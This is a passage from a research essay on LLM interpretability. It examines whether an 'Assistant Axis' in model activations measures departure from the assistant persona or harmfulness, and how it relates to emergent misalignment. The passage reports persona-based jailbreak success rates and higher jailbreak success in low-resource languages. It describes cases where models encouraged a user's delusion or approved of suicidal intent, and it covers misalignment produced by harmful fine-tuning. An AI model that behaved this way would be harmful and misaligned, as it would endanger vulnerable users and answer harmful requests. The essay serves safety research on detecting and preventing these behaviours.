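The choice of questions may matter more. Most of the questions Yoo and colleagues list ask for opinions or personal advice, such as whether newer is always better or how to maintain friendships, and none asks for code. The resulting "default" is the assistant in conversation, which may be a poor baseline for a misbehavior direction from a model trained on insecure code. Li and colleagues found that rewriting medical advice as code changed the misalignment direction, which is a reason to collect default responses in the same format as the misbehaving ones.

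The axis varies a lot with language. Yoo and colleagues found that axes from 30 other languages had cosines with the English axis ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Noise can't explain the low value for Swahili, since the axes from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. Languages with less text on the web had axes that differed more from the English one, and this trend held when the judge's filter was removed.

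The model's ordinary answers shift too. English was the only language whose average default response was above the threshold Lu and colleagues had set on the axis to mark the assistant's usual range. In the other 30, the model looked as if it had already moved toward role-play, although nobody had asked it to play a character. Yoo and colleagues suggest that in languages with little text, a smaller push is enough to reach full role-play, which would fit the higher success of jailbreaks there. The English axis may also partly measure whether a response is in English. In either case, a projection is informative only relative to the default in the same language.

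Lu and colleagues computed a separate assistant axis at every layer, and their main geometric results come from the middle layer. A misbehavior direction should be compared with the axis from the same layer of the same model, since layers can represent the same thing in different ways. Reporting only the best match across layers will inflate the apparent overlap, so it is better to fix the layer in advance or report all of them.

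### What lies at each end

The name "Assistant Axis" is an interpretation, and the roles at each end are a check on it. These are the five roles most closely aligned with each end of the first component:

| Model | Assistant end | Far end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic |
| Qwen 3 32B | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor |
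| Llama 3.3 70B | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard |

Most of the roles farthest from the assistant are harmless, although the trickster deceives people and the leviathan is dangerous. If the component measured goodness, criminals and tyrants should be among the farthest roles. Lu and colleagues also report that the angel and the demon are at a similar distance from the assistant. Both findings support interpreting the component as a measure of departure from the assistant persona.

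Qwen's third component is closer to a moral contrast. The caregiver, counselor and healer are at one end, and the hacker, spy, saboteur and smuggler are at the other. Principal components are at right angles to one another, so this contrast is separate from the first component. It isn't purely moral, since the robot is at the same end as the saboteur, and Lu and colleagues tentatively label it as running from empathetic to blunt. The third components of Gemma and Llama don't show the same pattern.

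Lu and colleagues also measured distance by directly computing the cosine between the default assistant's activation and each role vector. In Llama, the least similar roles were the procrastinator, the fool, the hoarder, the narcissist and the zealot. All five are people with faults, and none is on Llama's list in the table. Which characters count as far from the assistant therefore depends on the formula, and this one seems to reflect disapproval of a character more than the table's does.

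Traits are also more evaluative than roles. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, using the persona vector method. In all three models, the first component had conscientious at one end. The other end had mercurial and edgy in Gemma and Qwen, and flippant, petty and bitter in Llama. The words at that end are mostly unflattering, but Gemma's list also has whimsical and goofy, which are unprofessional without being bad. In Qwen, callous and cynical again appear on the third component, opposite benevolent and forgiving. The first trait component fits a contrast between professional and unprofessional manner better than one between harmless and harmful conduct. The two contrasts are harder to separate in Llama, where the component runs from agreeable to antagonistic.

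Writing style is a third possibility. Yoo and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a direction makes the model more likely to produce. On the English axis, the assistant end gave "recommendations" and "assistance", and the far end gave Chinese words for "eternal", "forever" and "astonishing". SAE latents showed a similar pattern across languages, with those aligned with the assistant end responding to explanatory and technical prose and those aligned with the far end responding to poetic imagery and painful memories. The Chinese axis was an exception, with "adherence" at one end and casual words such as "really" and "funny" at the other.

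If the axis mostly measures expository against literary prose, a villain who gives numbered instructions will be closer to the assistant than a kind poet will. This would still count against reading the axis as good versus bad, but it would also make the axis a poor measure of which character the model is playing. A useful control is to have the model write a poem as the default assistant and a technical manual as a pirate, and see which projects further from the assistant.

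### A map of traits without the assistant

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, mapped trait directions in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, without using the default assistant. They prompted the model to play well-known fictional characters at opposite ends of 385 trait scales, such as joyful to miserable, and took the difference in mean activations between the two ends of each scale. They then compared how these directions relate to one another with how the same traits relate in tens of millions of human ratings of fictional characters, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the two patterns.

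Two components explained most of the variance. The first (37%) concerned intellectual competence and included scales such as knowledgeable to ignorant and precise to vague. The second (22%) concerned warmth and included scales such as kind to cruel and forgiving to vengeful. Geng and colleagues note that these components match two dimensions that psychologists found in 1968 in people's impressions of personality, an intellectual good–bad axis and a social good–bad axis.

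This result complicates both readings because "bad" has at least two meanings here. The first component separates the careful from the sloppy, and cruelty lies mainly on the second. Analysts and evaluators could be at the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis because they are competent. If so, a model that departs from the assistant by becoming vague and theatrical might move along a competence dimension without becoming crueler. But nobody has shown that Geng and colleagues' first component is the same as Lu and colleagues'. The two studies used different models and methods, and Geng and colleagues didn't test whether their directions affect behavior.

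The team found that naming only a trait in the prompt suppressed the model's answers for negative traits, so they added characters known for those traits. A similar map built from bare instructions may therefore contain weak versions of its villains. The team also projected the quoted lines of 256 characters onto the trait directions, and the results agreed in direction with human ratings for 93% of them. The failures were characters whose speech is misleading, such as Little John, whose blunt lines came out as cold although people rate him as warm. Activations averaged over a response can reflect how someone talks more than what that person is like, which is a particular risk when the harmful speaker is a courteous assistant.

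### The axis before assistant training

Lu and colleagues ran role-play responses from the chat version of Gemma through the base version, which has had no post-training, and repeated the analysis. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the default assistant's responses were again at one end of the first component. Each role's vectors in the two models had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

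The base model only read this text, though, and both models processed identical words. The result shows that the base model already distinguishes assistant-like writing from a bard's when it reads them. It doesn't show that the characters it would write by itself vary in the same way. (The paper also lists the same Gemma roles as the chat model's in one table and the base model's in another, so one pair of labels is probably swapped. Both versions have bards and bohemians at the far end.)

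In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength. When steered toward the assistant, the models wrote more completions whose speakers were therapists or consultants and fewer whose speakers had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and less curious.

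Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful, harmless human characters that the base model already knew, and that post-training added associations such as being an AI. The experiment supports "helpful" better than "harmless" because it recorded the speakers' purposes and self-descriptions, not whether they would do harm. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a compatible pattern for persona vectors, in which post-training mostly changed how strongly the model expressed a trait. Most of the suppression happened during direct preference optimization, a stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

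The axis already exists in base models, which have no trained default persona, so it can't originally have meant departure from one. Before post-training, it seems closer to a contrast between practical, helping speakers and spiritual or theatrical ones, and post-training then put the assistant near one end. However, the base models' training data may have included chatbot transcripts, so some idea of an AI assistant could already have been present. The direction also makes speakers kinder before any assistant exists, so it has some evaluative content, which leaves room for the good-versus-bad reading.

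## Testing what movement away from the assistant does to behavior

The geometry of the Assistant Axis is consistent with both readings, so Lu and colleagues also moved models along the axis and recorded how the models behaved. If the line version of the departure reading is right, moving a model away from the Assistant should be enough to cause harm. On the permission version, the outcome also depends on the new character. None of these experiments measured a shared misbehavior direction, so they test each reading's predictions about behavior but not about projections.

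### Steering away changes who is speaking

Lu and colleagues added a multiple of the axis to a middle layer's activations at every token. They first tested whether this changed the model's identity. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, because an unsteered model usually plays these while still calling itself an AI. They tested each role with four system prompts and five questions, such as "What is your name?", for a total of 1,000 combinations, and used a judge model to label who was speaking in each answer.

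Steering away from the assistant persona made all three models more likely to drop the AI identity. Qwen tended to take on human identities. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, it named the Alibaba lab that built it without steering, but São Paulo with steering. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities. Llama switched most often, and split evenly between human and nonhuman identities. Stronger steering made the prose theatrical and mystical, especially in Gemma and Llama. For example, Gemma professed devotion to "the statistical gospel" when playing a statistician.

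One of these characters, a nutritionist played by a steered Qwen, claimed to be a registered dietitian with over a decade of experience, which could mislead someone who wanted medical advice. But the characters are theatrical rather than cruel, like the bards and bohemians at the far end of persona space. This is further evidence against treating the Assistant Axis as a moral scale, though it is weaker evidence against the good-versus-bad reading, which is about a different direction. The identity test also can't refute the line version, because questions about names and origins give a model little opportunity to do harm.

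Steering single SAE latents can also produce this change. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), doing so on role-play prompts moved a model between assistant and character, both in its text and along a similar axis. The paper used that axis only to measure the movement and did not assume it was the single correct assistant direction.

### An asymmetry in harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested for harmful behavior with persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to be someone who would comply with a harmful request. They sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a question from an existing dataset covering 44 kinds of harm. The judge model's ratings matched a human evaluator's on 91.6% of 200 answers.

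The unsteered models gave harmful answers to 65.3 to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% without the persona prompt. Steering toward the assistant cut the jailbreak rate substantially, mostly without making the models refuse. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of vandalism, and Qwen, playing a tax evader, suggested negotiating with suppliers instead of setting up shell companies. Steering away from the assistant raised the rate only slightly, and the text deteriorated at high strengths.

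Yoo and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Qwen 3 32B. They tested 315 unsafe requests in each of nine languages, using a single jailbreak that tells the model to play a harmful character. The unsteered model gave clear and useful help with these requests 51.1% of the time. Steering toward the assistant at a strength of 0.75 reduced this to 22.9%, and steering away at 0.5 raised it to 57.7%. Per unit of steering, moving toward the assistant changed the rate almost three times as much as moving away.

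Some of the asymmetry in Lu and colleagues' results could be a ceiling effect, since a model that already gives harmful answers 88.5% of the time can't get much worse. That explanation works less well for Yoo and colleagues' results, where the baseline left about as much room above as below. (The average could still hide individual languages with rates near 0 or 100%.)

The permission version explains the asymmetry more naturally. A jailbreak raises both factors in that version's harm rate, because it takes the model out of its default persona and supplies a villain to replace it. Steering further away can then add little harm, since most responses are already outside the default and the villain stays the same, but steering back can remove a lot. For example, suppose the villain does harm in 57% of its responses. If 90% of the model's responses are outside the default, its harm rate is 51%.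 Raising that share to 100% gives 57%, and lowering it to 40% gives 23%. I chose these inputs to match Yoo and colleagues' rates, so the close fit shows only that the explanation is possible.

If the speaker moved along a simple line from good to bad, every step away from the assistant would make it worse. With a baseline near 50%, steering away should then increase misbehavior about as much as steering back reduces it. The departure reading has the same difficulty if it also assumes a single line. The good-versus-bad reading could still hold if the jailbreak has already made the speaker about as bad as it can get, or if the Assistant Axis isn't the moral direction.

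Neither study steers the model away from the assistant without a persona prompt and then asks the harmful questions, which would be the best test of this. Lu and colleagues give the rate without a jailbreak only for unsteered models. The line version predicts that steering would raise that rate toward jailbreak levels, while the permission version predicts a much smaller rise if the character that appears is a mystic or a dietitian.

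Steering can also increase harm for reasons unrelated to the character. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a conscientious and agreeable personality. This was one of the safest personalities they tried when they used a prompt, but the most dangerous when they used a steering vector, with harmful answers 81.8% of the time. In that model, the conscientiousness vector points away from the direction that drives refusals, so steering with it probably weakened refusal. The reversal also appeared in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but steering did much less damage in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models. Researchers should therefore check a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction before attributing a rise in harm to departure from the assistant persona or to badness.

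### The two-turn experiment

Lu and colleagues' two-turn experiment tests what happens when a model leaves the assistant for either a harmful or a harmless character, whereas jailbreak prompts ask only for harmful ones. For the first turn, they combined 275 role prompts with 10 questions unrelated to the role or to anything harmful, which gave 2,750 openings. They projected the mean activation of each first response onto the Assistant Axis. They then followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, for a total of 1.21 million conversations. For each opening, they measured the share of the 440 second answers that were harmful.

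Openings farther from the assistant led to more harm, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these gives the share of variance that a straight-line relationship with position explains:

$$0.39^2 \approx 0.15, \qquad 0.52^2 \approx 0.27.$$

Position therefore explains 15 to 27% of the differences in harm between openings. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain most of the rest, because a rate based on 440 answers has a standard error of at most 2.4 percentage points. A curved relationship might explain somewhat more, but the openings clearly differ in other ways that affect harm.

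One of those differences is the character. The angel and the demon were at a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon led to more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end, while farther away their rate ranged from low to high. Anthropic's summary of the work also describes some distant personas complying at substantial rates and others not.

A toy version of the permission account produces correlations of about the right size. Let $x$ be distance from the assistant, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose that a share $p$ of characters are willing to do harm, regardless of distance, and that a willing character does harm at rate $x$ while the others do none. The share of variance that distance explains is then

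$$R^2 = \frac{p}{4 - 3p}.$$

If half the characters are willing, $R^2$ is 0.20 and the correlation is 0.45, near the middle of the observed range. The permission version would therefore predict a modest correlation even if leaving the assistant persona is a strict requirement for harm. Other models could produce the same correlation, so the triangular shape and the angel–demon comparison are better evidence.

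The results count against the line version, which predicts that the angel and the demon will behave alike. They don't distinguish the permission version from the good-versus-bad reading, because both predict more harm from the demon. Those two differ only in their predictions for the angel's projection onto the shared direction, which Lu and colleagues didn't measure. The role prompt also stays in the conversation during the second turn, so it could cause both the position on the axis and the harm without one causing the other.

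### Drift in ordinary conversations

Models can also move along the axis when nobody asks them to play a role. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. These included coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Each simulated user had 100 conversations of each type with each tested model.

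Coding and writing conversations mostly kept the models near the assistant persona, while therapy-like and philosophical ones moved them well away from it. This pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, though Gemma also drifted during writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations.

To find out what drives the movement, Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. A regression on these embeddings explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the model's next response, but only 10% of the variance in how far that response moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model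 describe its inner experience moved it away.

In these results, the model seems to respond to the user's latest message more than it slides gradually, as the word "drift" suggests. Its movement over a conversation may come largely from the user's messages becoming more personal or philosophical. The regression also raises a measurement problem, because some of the apparent drift may be a change of subject. An answer about grief differs from an answer about eigenvalues even when the same character gives both.

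In one conversation, Qwen moved back toward the assistant after first moving away. The user jailbroke Qwen by telling it to play a broker of insider information, and its projection fell as it answered unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the projection returned to the assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests. The user had not appealed to its morals, so this fits the departure reading well, but it is a single conversation.

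Two other cases involved simulated vulnerable users. In one, Qwen moved from cautious answers to encouraging a user's growing belief that they had discovered a theory of AI consciousness, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In the other, Llama claimed a special bond with a distressed user and later responded with approval to a message that suggested suicidal intent. The projection fell during both conversations. Both models were affectionate and agreeable, and they did harm by going along with the user, not by playing a villain. This behavior is easier to describe as leaving a careful assistant persona than as becoming evil, although a broad enough representation of harm could include it. The cases can't show how often this happens, because Lu and colleagues selected them as illustrations.

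Evidence from newer models is mainly behavioral, and it qualifies the finding that coding keeps a model near the assistant. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions, some with more than 2,000 user turns. They copied the context of one long session at 12 points and asked 23 models, including frontier and reasoning models, short questions about themselves. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. On a four-point scale of how assistant-like the answers sounded, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. The drop was not reliably larger or smaller in reasoning models.

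Most of this change was in manner. A model that had denied having preferences might name Python as its favorite programming language. Models also became wordier and less reliable at following output formats when they had no tools. If every kind of departure from the assistant persona caused harm, long coding sessions should make models more dangerous. Ding and colleagues didn't test this prediction, since they looked at style and task performance rather than willingness to do harm. They also didn't measure activations, so it's unclear whether these models had moved along anything like the Assistant Axis.

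### Holding the model near the assistant

Activation capping prevents the projection onto the Assistant Axis from falling below a minimum. At each chosen layer, it applies the rule

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum projection. If the projection is already above $\tau$, nothing changes. Otherwise, the rule adds just enough of $v$ to reach $\tau$. With $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $\tau = 2$, the activation $(3, 1)$ projects to 3 and stays the same. The activation $(1, 0)$ projects to 0.8, so the rule adds $1.2v$ and produces $(1.96, 0.72)$, which projects to 2.

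Lu and colleagues tried several thresholds and ranges of layers in Qwen and Llama. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each network. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 earlier responses, which they say is about where the average default response lies. That is puzzling, because the default assistant should be more assistant-like than most role-play. Anyone reproducing the method should check the threshold against default responses. The threshold also needs recalibrating for each language, because a cap at the English threshold would alter Qwen's ordinary answers in the other languages that Yoo and colleagues tested.

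Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful answers to the 1,100 jailbreaks by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary gives a figure of roughly 50%. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a news article about the research, reports that the rate of harmful answers fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama. Roughly 50% is the safer estimate because both of these drops are about half.

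The cap did not noticeably reduce performance on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Qwen's mathematics score rose from 81% to 83%. But Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly for their results on these same tests and jailbreaks, so the method may look better than it is. The tests also omit fiction and role-play, where keeping a model close to the assistant seems most likely to hurt performance.

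When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations with vulnerable users under the cap, Qwen's replies no longer encouraged the delusion, and Llama's replies acknowledged the signs of distress and suggested seeking support from other people. These replays are stronger evidence than the drift alone because the user's messages were identical and only the activations differed. They show that changing activations along the axis can prevent the harm.

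These experiments don't show why capping along the Assistant Axis works. Capping along the first principal component of persona space was less effective against jailbreaks in both models. That component doesn't capture the difference between playing a character and playing none, so this difference may account for some of the Assistant Axis cap's effect. But the axis might also contain a moral component.

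In the earlier toy model, a moral component could produce the same result. The first coordinate is harm, with −1 for harmful and 1 for harmless, and the second is character. If a fifth of the roles used to build the assistant direction are villains, that direction is $(0.4, 2)$. A villain at $(-1, -1)$ is well below the default assistant's projection, and a cap at the default's level moves it to about $(-0.54, 1.31)$. The cap acts mostly on character, but it also moves the villain almost a quarter of the way from harmful to harmless. Harmful behavior could therefore fall even if it depended only on the first coordinate. Capping would work under either reading as long as the two directions overlap.

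## Separating the misbehavior direction from the assistant direction by intervention

A sharper test than capping is to split the misbehavior direction into a part along the assistant direction and a part at right angles to it, then remove or add each part separately. In July 2026, Nadaf ran one arm of this experiment and found that removing only the right-angle part still prevented emergent misalignment. This result counts against the line version of the departure reading, but the permission version can explain it.

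### The test, step by step

1. Extract both directions from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. A direction computed from a fine-tuned model, like the one in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, can carry traces of the training data.
2. Measure the overlap between the two directions and compare it with the overlap expected by chance.
3. Subtract the shared part, which researchers call orthogonalizing. If $u$ is the misbehavior direction and $a$ is the assistant direction, both of length 1, the remainder is $r = u - (u \cdot a)\,a$. It is at right angles to $a$.
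4. Remove the remainder from the activations, or add it to them, and count the misaligned answers.

Removing $r$ doesn't change the projection onto $a$ at that layer, because $r$ is orthogonal to $a$. If the misbehavior still stops, a change in that projection can't be the direct cause.

In the earlier toy example, the first number measures harm, the second measures departure, and the average misbehaving response is $(5, 4)$. The misbehavior direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the assistant direction is $(0, -1)$, taking it out of the misbehavior direction leaves a remainder of $(0.6, 0)$, which involves only harm. Removing this remainder's direction from the average response turns $(5, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$, a harmless response that is still far from the assistant. Removing the assistant direction instead gives $(5, 0)$, a harmful response in the assistant's usual manner. These are the two mixed cells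 that distinguish the readings.

### Extracting a subspace from identical text

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer a question under a neutral system prompt that described no speaker. Nadaf then ran the question and answer back through the model twice, once after a system prompt about "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt about a cautious and helpful writer. Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer's tokens in each run and subtracted one average from the other. The answer was identical in both runs, so the difference reflects the description of the writer rather than the wording of the answer.

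Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), varying the description of the two writers from question to question. The resulting differences don't all point the same way. At each of layers 18, 24 and 30 of the model's 48, Nadaf kept the four perpendicular directions that best summarize them, instead of averaging them into one. These directions span a rank-4 subspace, which can be projected out like a single direction, removing four components at once.

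Two checks support interpreting the subspace as a representation of the writer. First, subspaces from the four domains overlapped at 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces, so the representation isn't specific to one topic. Second, Nadaf built subspaces from contrasts in writing style, such as formal and casual. Only about 18% of the reckless-writer subspace lay inside the style subspace. That is well above chance, but style probably doesn't explain most of the structure.

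The model wrote the answers under a neutral prompt, so they probably sounded like ordinary careful advice and fit the description of the careful writer better than that of the reckless one. This mismatch is a possible confound because part of the difference could reflect it. Repeating the extraction with answers written under the reckless prompt would test for this.

### What the overlap of 0.565 describes

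Nadaf's overlap of 0.565 with the assistant direction is a mean cosine over the three layers. For two single vectors, squaring this gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other:

$$0.565^2 \approx 0.32.$$

But a cosine compares two vectors, and the subspace has four at each layer. The reported cosine could be between the assistant direction and the subspace's leading direction, in which case 32% of the leading direction lies along the assistant direction. It could also be between the assistant direction and the closest vector in the subspace, in which case 32% of the assistant direction lies inside the subspace. The positive sign slightly favors the second interpretation. Nadaf oriented the subspace toward misalignment, so its leading direction should have a negative cosine with a vector that points toward the assistant, unless the reported figure is an absolute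 value.

The overlap expected by chance is $\sqrt{1/5120} \approx 0.014$ if the comparison is between two vectors, or $\sqrt{4/5120} \approx 0.028$ if it is between a vector and a rank-4 subspace. The observed overlap is 20 to 40 times as large, so chance doesn't explain it.

Random geometry is an easy baseline to exceed, though, because a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and any two vectors computed from them tend to overlap. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a cosine of 0.57 between the misalignment directions from fine-tuning on financial and on sports advice. When they whitened the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, the cosine fell to 0.04. Nadaf's 0.565 might shrink in the same way. A more informative baseline would be the assistant direction's overlap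 with the style and topic subspaces, which Nadaf had already built.

### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf fine-tuned the model on reckless financial advice while projecting the subspace out of the activations. If the columns of $Q$ are the four perpendicular directions at a layer, each activation becomes

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h.$$

Nadaf applied the projection to every token throughout training. It also blocks the training signal that would otherwise flow back through those directions, so the model can't learn to use them at those layers. Nadaf then switched the projection off and tested the model on 83 questions, including Betley's eight. The results therefore show the effect of removing the subspace during training, not during testing.

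| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Random subspace removed during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Reckless-writer subspace removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| The same subspace, made orthogonal to the assistant direction, removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Reckless-writer subspace removed after fine-tuning | 17.7%, down from 27.9% |
| Random subspace removed after fine-tuning | 28.2% |
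| Leading direction added to the original model, at the highest dose that kept it coherent | 45.4% |

The first three rates come from 2,100 answers each, pooled over three training runs. With removal, the misalignment rate was zero at every checkpoint, 0.02% after a second pass through the data, and zero when the training data was advice about extreme sports.

The orthogonalized version has fewer answers, 700, and none were misaligned. If those answers were independent, this would rule out a true misalignment rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. Answers to the same question are correlated, so the real bound is looser, but the result still rules out a rate near 27.7%. Average alignment scores were also nearly the same, at 93.4 out of 100 for the full subspace and 92.4 for the orthogonalized one, compared with 34.0 for harmful fine-tuning alone.

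For the injection experiment, Nadaf added only the subspace's leading direction to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. The dose is a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. Misaligned answers rose from 0% at a dose of 0.10 to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4% at 0.30, while a random vector of the same length produced none at any of these doses. At 0.50 the model mostly wrote gibberish. A different averaging rule, which includes answers close to the training topics, gives 58.3% instead of 45.4%. Both figures are well above the fine-tuned model's rate, so adding this direction is enough to cause misalignment.

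Removing the subspace after training was much less effective, cutting misalignment by only 36% (95% interval 17 to 52%). Nadaf suggests that a trained model may express its misalignment partly through other routes, or that projection may be a weaker intervention at that stage. In the transfer test by Soligo and colleagues, removing a direction taken from one misaligned model eliminated more than three quarters of another's misalignment, so the reckless-writer subspace may miss part of what a shared misbehavior direction captures. Nadaf describes an earlier measurement in which the subspace overlapped strongly with a direction computed from misaligned behavior, but cautions that the setup has since been superseded and the raw data did not survive. Applying these results to such a direction would first require measuring its overlap with the subspace.

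### What the orthogonalized result rules out

Removing the orthogonalized subspace leaves the assistant direction free, so harmful fine-tuning could still have moved the model along it. If that movement were enough to cause misalignment, as in the line version of the departure reading, the misalignment rate should have stayed well above zero. The result also rules out the worry that led Nadaf to run this arm, that the projection worked only by interfering with the assistant direction.

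Nadaf's result fits the permission version and the good-versus-bad reading equally well. Removing the difference between reckless and careful writers could block the harmful character without stopping the model from leaving the assistant persona.

The result also doesn't show that the assistant component has no effect. The misalignment rate was zero with both versions of the removal, so any extra contribution from that component couldn't be detected. Removing the assistant component alone might also prevent misalignment.

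One assistant vector may not capture every kind of departure. Suppose each response has three coordinates, for harm, for departure along the assistant direction, and for some other kind of departure. A misbehavior direction of $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ would contain no harm. Orthogonalizing it against $(0, 1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 0, 0.8)$, which is still pure departure. Removing that remainder might prevent misalignment, which would look like evidence for the good-versus-bad reading even though the distance version was true. A better test would orthogonalize the misbehavior subspace against several components of persona space.

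Nadaf built the subspace from two prompts describing harmful and helpful writers, which also favors the good-versus-bad reading. The finding that this subspace controls misalignment doesn't rule out that one built from harmless departures from the assistant persona would too. One could test this by building a subspace from the contrast between the default assistant and harmless characters, such as pirates and poets, then running the same removal.

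The random control is also limited because a random rank-4 subspace contains on average only 4/5120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length, and Nadaf notes that the reckless-writer subspace contains much more. Removing any subspace that the model uses heavily might disrupt harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf did not run a usage-matched control, which would remove an unrelated subspace containing a similar share of the activations' squared length. The style subspace is a natural candidate because Nadaf built it from equally varied contrasts.

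### Whether the model lost the ability to play a character

The projection also removed the behavior Nadaf was trying to teach. After ordinary fine-tuning, 90.2% of scored answers to financial questions gave reckless advice. With the subspace removed during training, none did, and the orthogonalized version reduced the rate to 0.2%. Reckless financial advice and broad misalignment may depend on the same representation. Alternatively, the model may have become unable to learn any character other than the assistant, in which case the result would be weak evidence about whether the subspace tracks badness.

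The financial score can't distinguish between these explanations because it comes from the same alignment rating as the main result. A model that becomes better aligned on every question automatically fails the test for reckless advice. A benign fine-tune kept its trained behavior perfectly under the projection, but this is uninformative for the same reason. Nadaf had a test of whether a model can still depict a capable bad author on request, but did not run it on this model.

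Two of Nadaf's other experiments are relevant, though both altered weights instead of activations. In one, Nadaf kept harmful fine-tuning from changing the weights along eight directions that earlier misaligned models had used heavily. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell only slightly more than with a random constraint. When a prompt asked for the voice of a bad author, the model's preference for text in that voice fell from 9.3 to 3.5 on a log-probability scale, compared with 9.6 under the random constraint. Intervening on such directions can therefore damage a model's ability to play a villain.

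The other experiment suggests that the two abilities are partly separate. Nadaf extracted a misaligned-assistant direction by describing the speaker as either a misaligned or an aligned assistant, and a small villain-quoting subspace by asking an ordinary assistant to quote either a villain or a neutral character. About 99% of the misaligned-assistant direction remained after Nadaf projected out the villain-quoting subspace. Removing the main villain-quoting direction from the weights reduced the model's preference for villainous text much more than its preference for misaligned answers. But despite the geometric separation, removing what remained of the misaligned-assistant direction did not selectively reduce misalignment.

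The contrast between a misaligned and an aligned assistant is also a better starting point for the main experiment. Both prompts describe an assistant, so the difference between them should contain less departure from the assistant persona than the contrast between two writers does. If removing a subspace built from the assistant contrast also prevented misalignment, the result would be harder to explain by departure.

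A test of role-playing ability should cover harmless characters as well as villains. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that emergent misalignment damages a model's ability to simulate distinct, consistent characters. They have models answer a questionnaire about moral values in different roles, then measure how much the answers vary between characters and within each one. Running their measures on the original model, the misaligned fine-tune and the model trained without the subspace would show whether the projection preserves the ability to play characters. The original model is needed as a baseline because, if Costa and Vicente are right, the misaligned fine-tune is already impaired.

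### A related experiment in which steering backfired

Drake and Eberstadt used the same kind of projection on Qwen2.5 models. Their persona direction is the difference between mean activations on misaligned and aligned responses. Because it comes from models that already misbehave, it may mix harm with departure from the assistant persona, so it can't be used to tell which of the two a shared misbehavior direction tracks. Their results are still relevant to the worry about lost abilities and to the design of the missing experimental arms.

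They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with an adapter. Projecting out the persona direction during training reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while projecting out a random direction reduced them only to 4.4%. The model still learned much of the narrow task, with 8.0% of its coherent code samples insecure, compared with 10.4% under the random control. The result comes from one training run and the reduction was partial, but the measure of narrow skill doesn't depend on the alignment rating. The experiment shows that removing a misalignment direction need not stop a model from learning the trained behavior, at least when that behavior is writing code rather than playing a reckless adviser.

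Removing the direction after training also partly reduced misalignment. In a 32-billion-parameter model misaligned by bad medical advice, the misalignment rate fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing the persona direction derived from insecure code had no such effect on the medical model. The direction that matters after training seems to depend on the training data, which is another reason not to assume that Nadaf's subspace represents every shared misbehavior direction.

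Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice and subtracted a multiple of the direction from its activations throughout training, rather than projecting the direction out. Surprisingly, this steering increased misalignment. In their first run, the misalignment rate rose from 24.0% to 37.8% with moderate steering and to 51.2% with strong steering. Over three runs, strong steering raised the average from 24.2% to 49.7%, while random vectors gave 15.5 to 19.4%.

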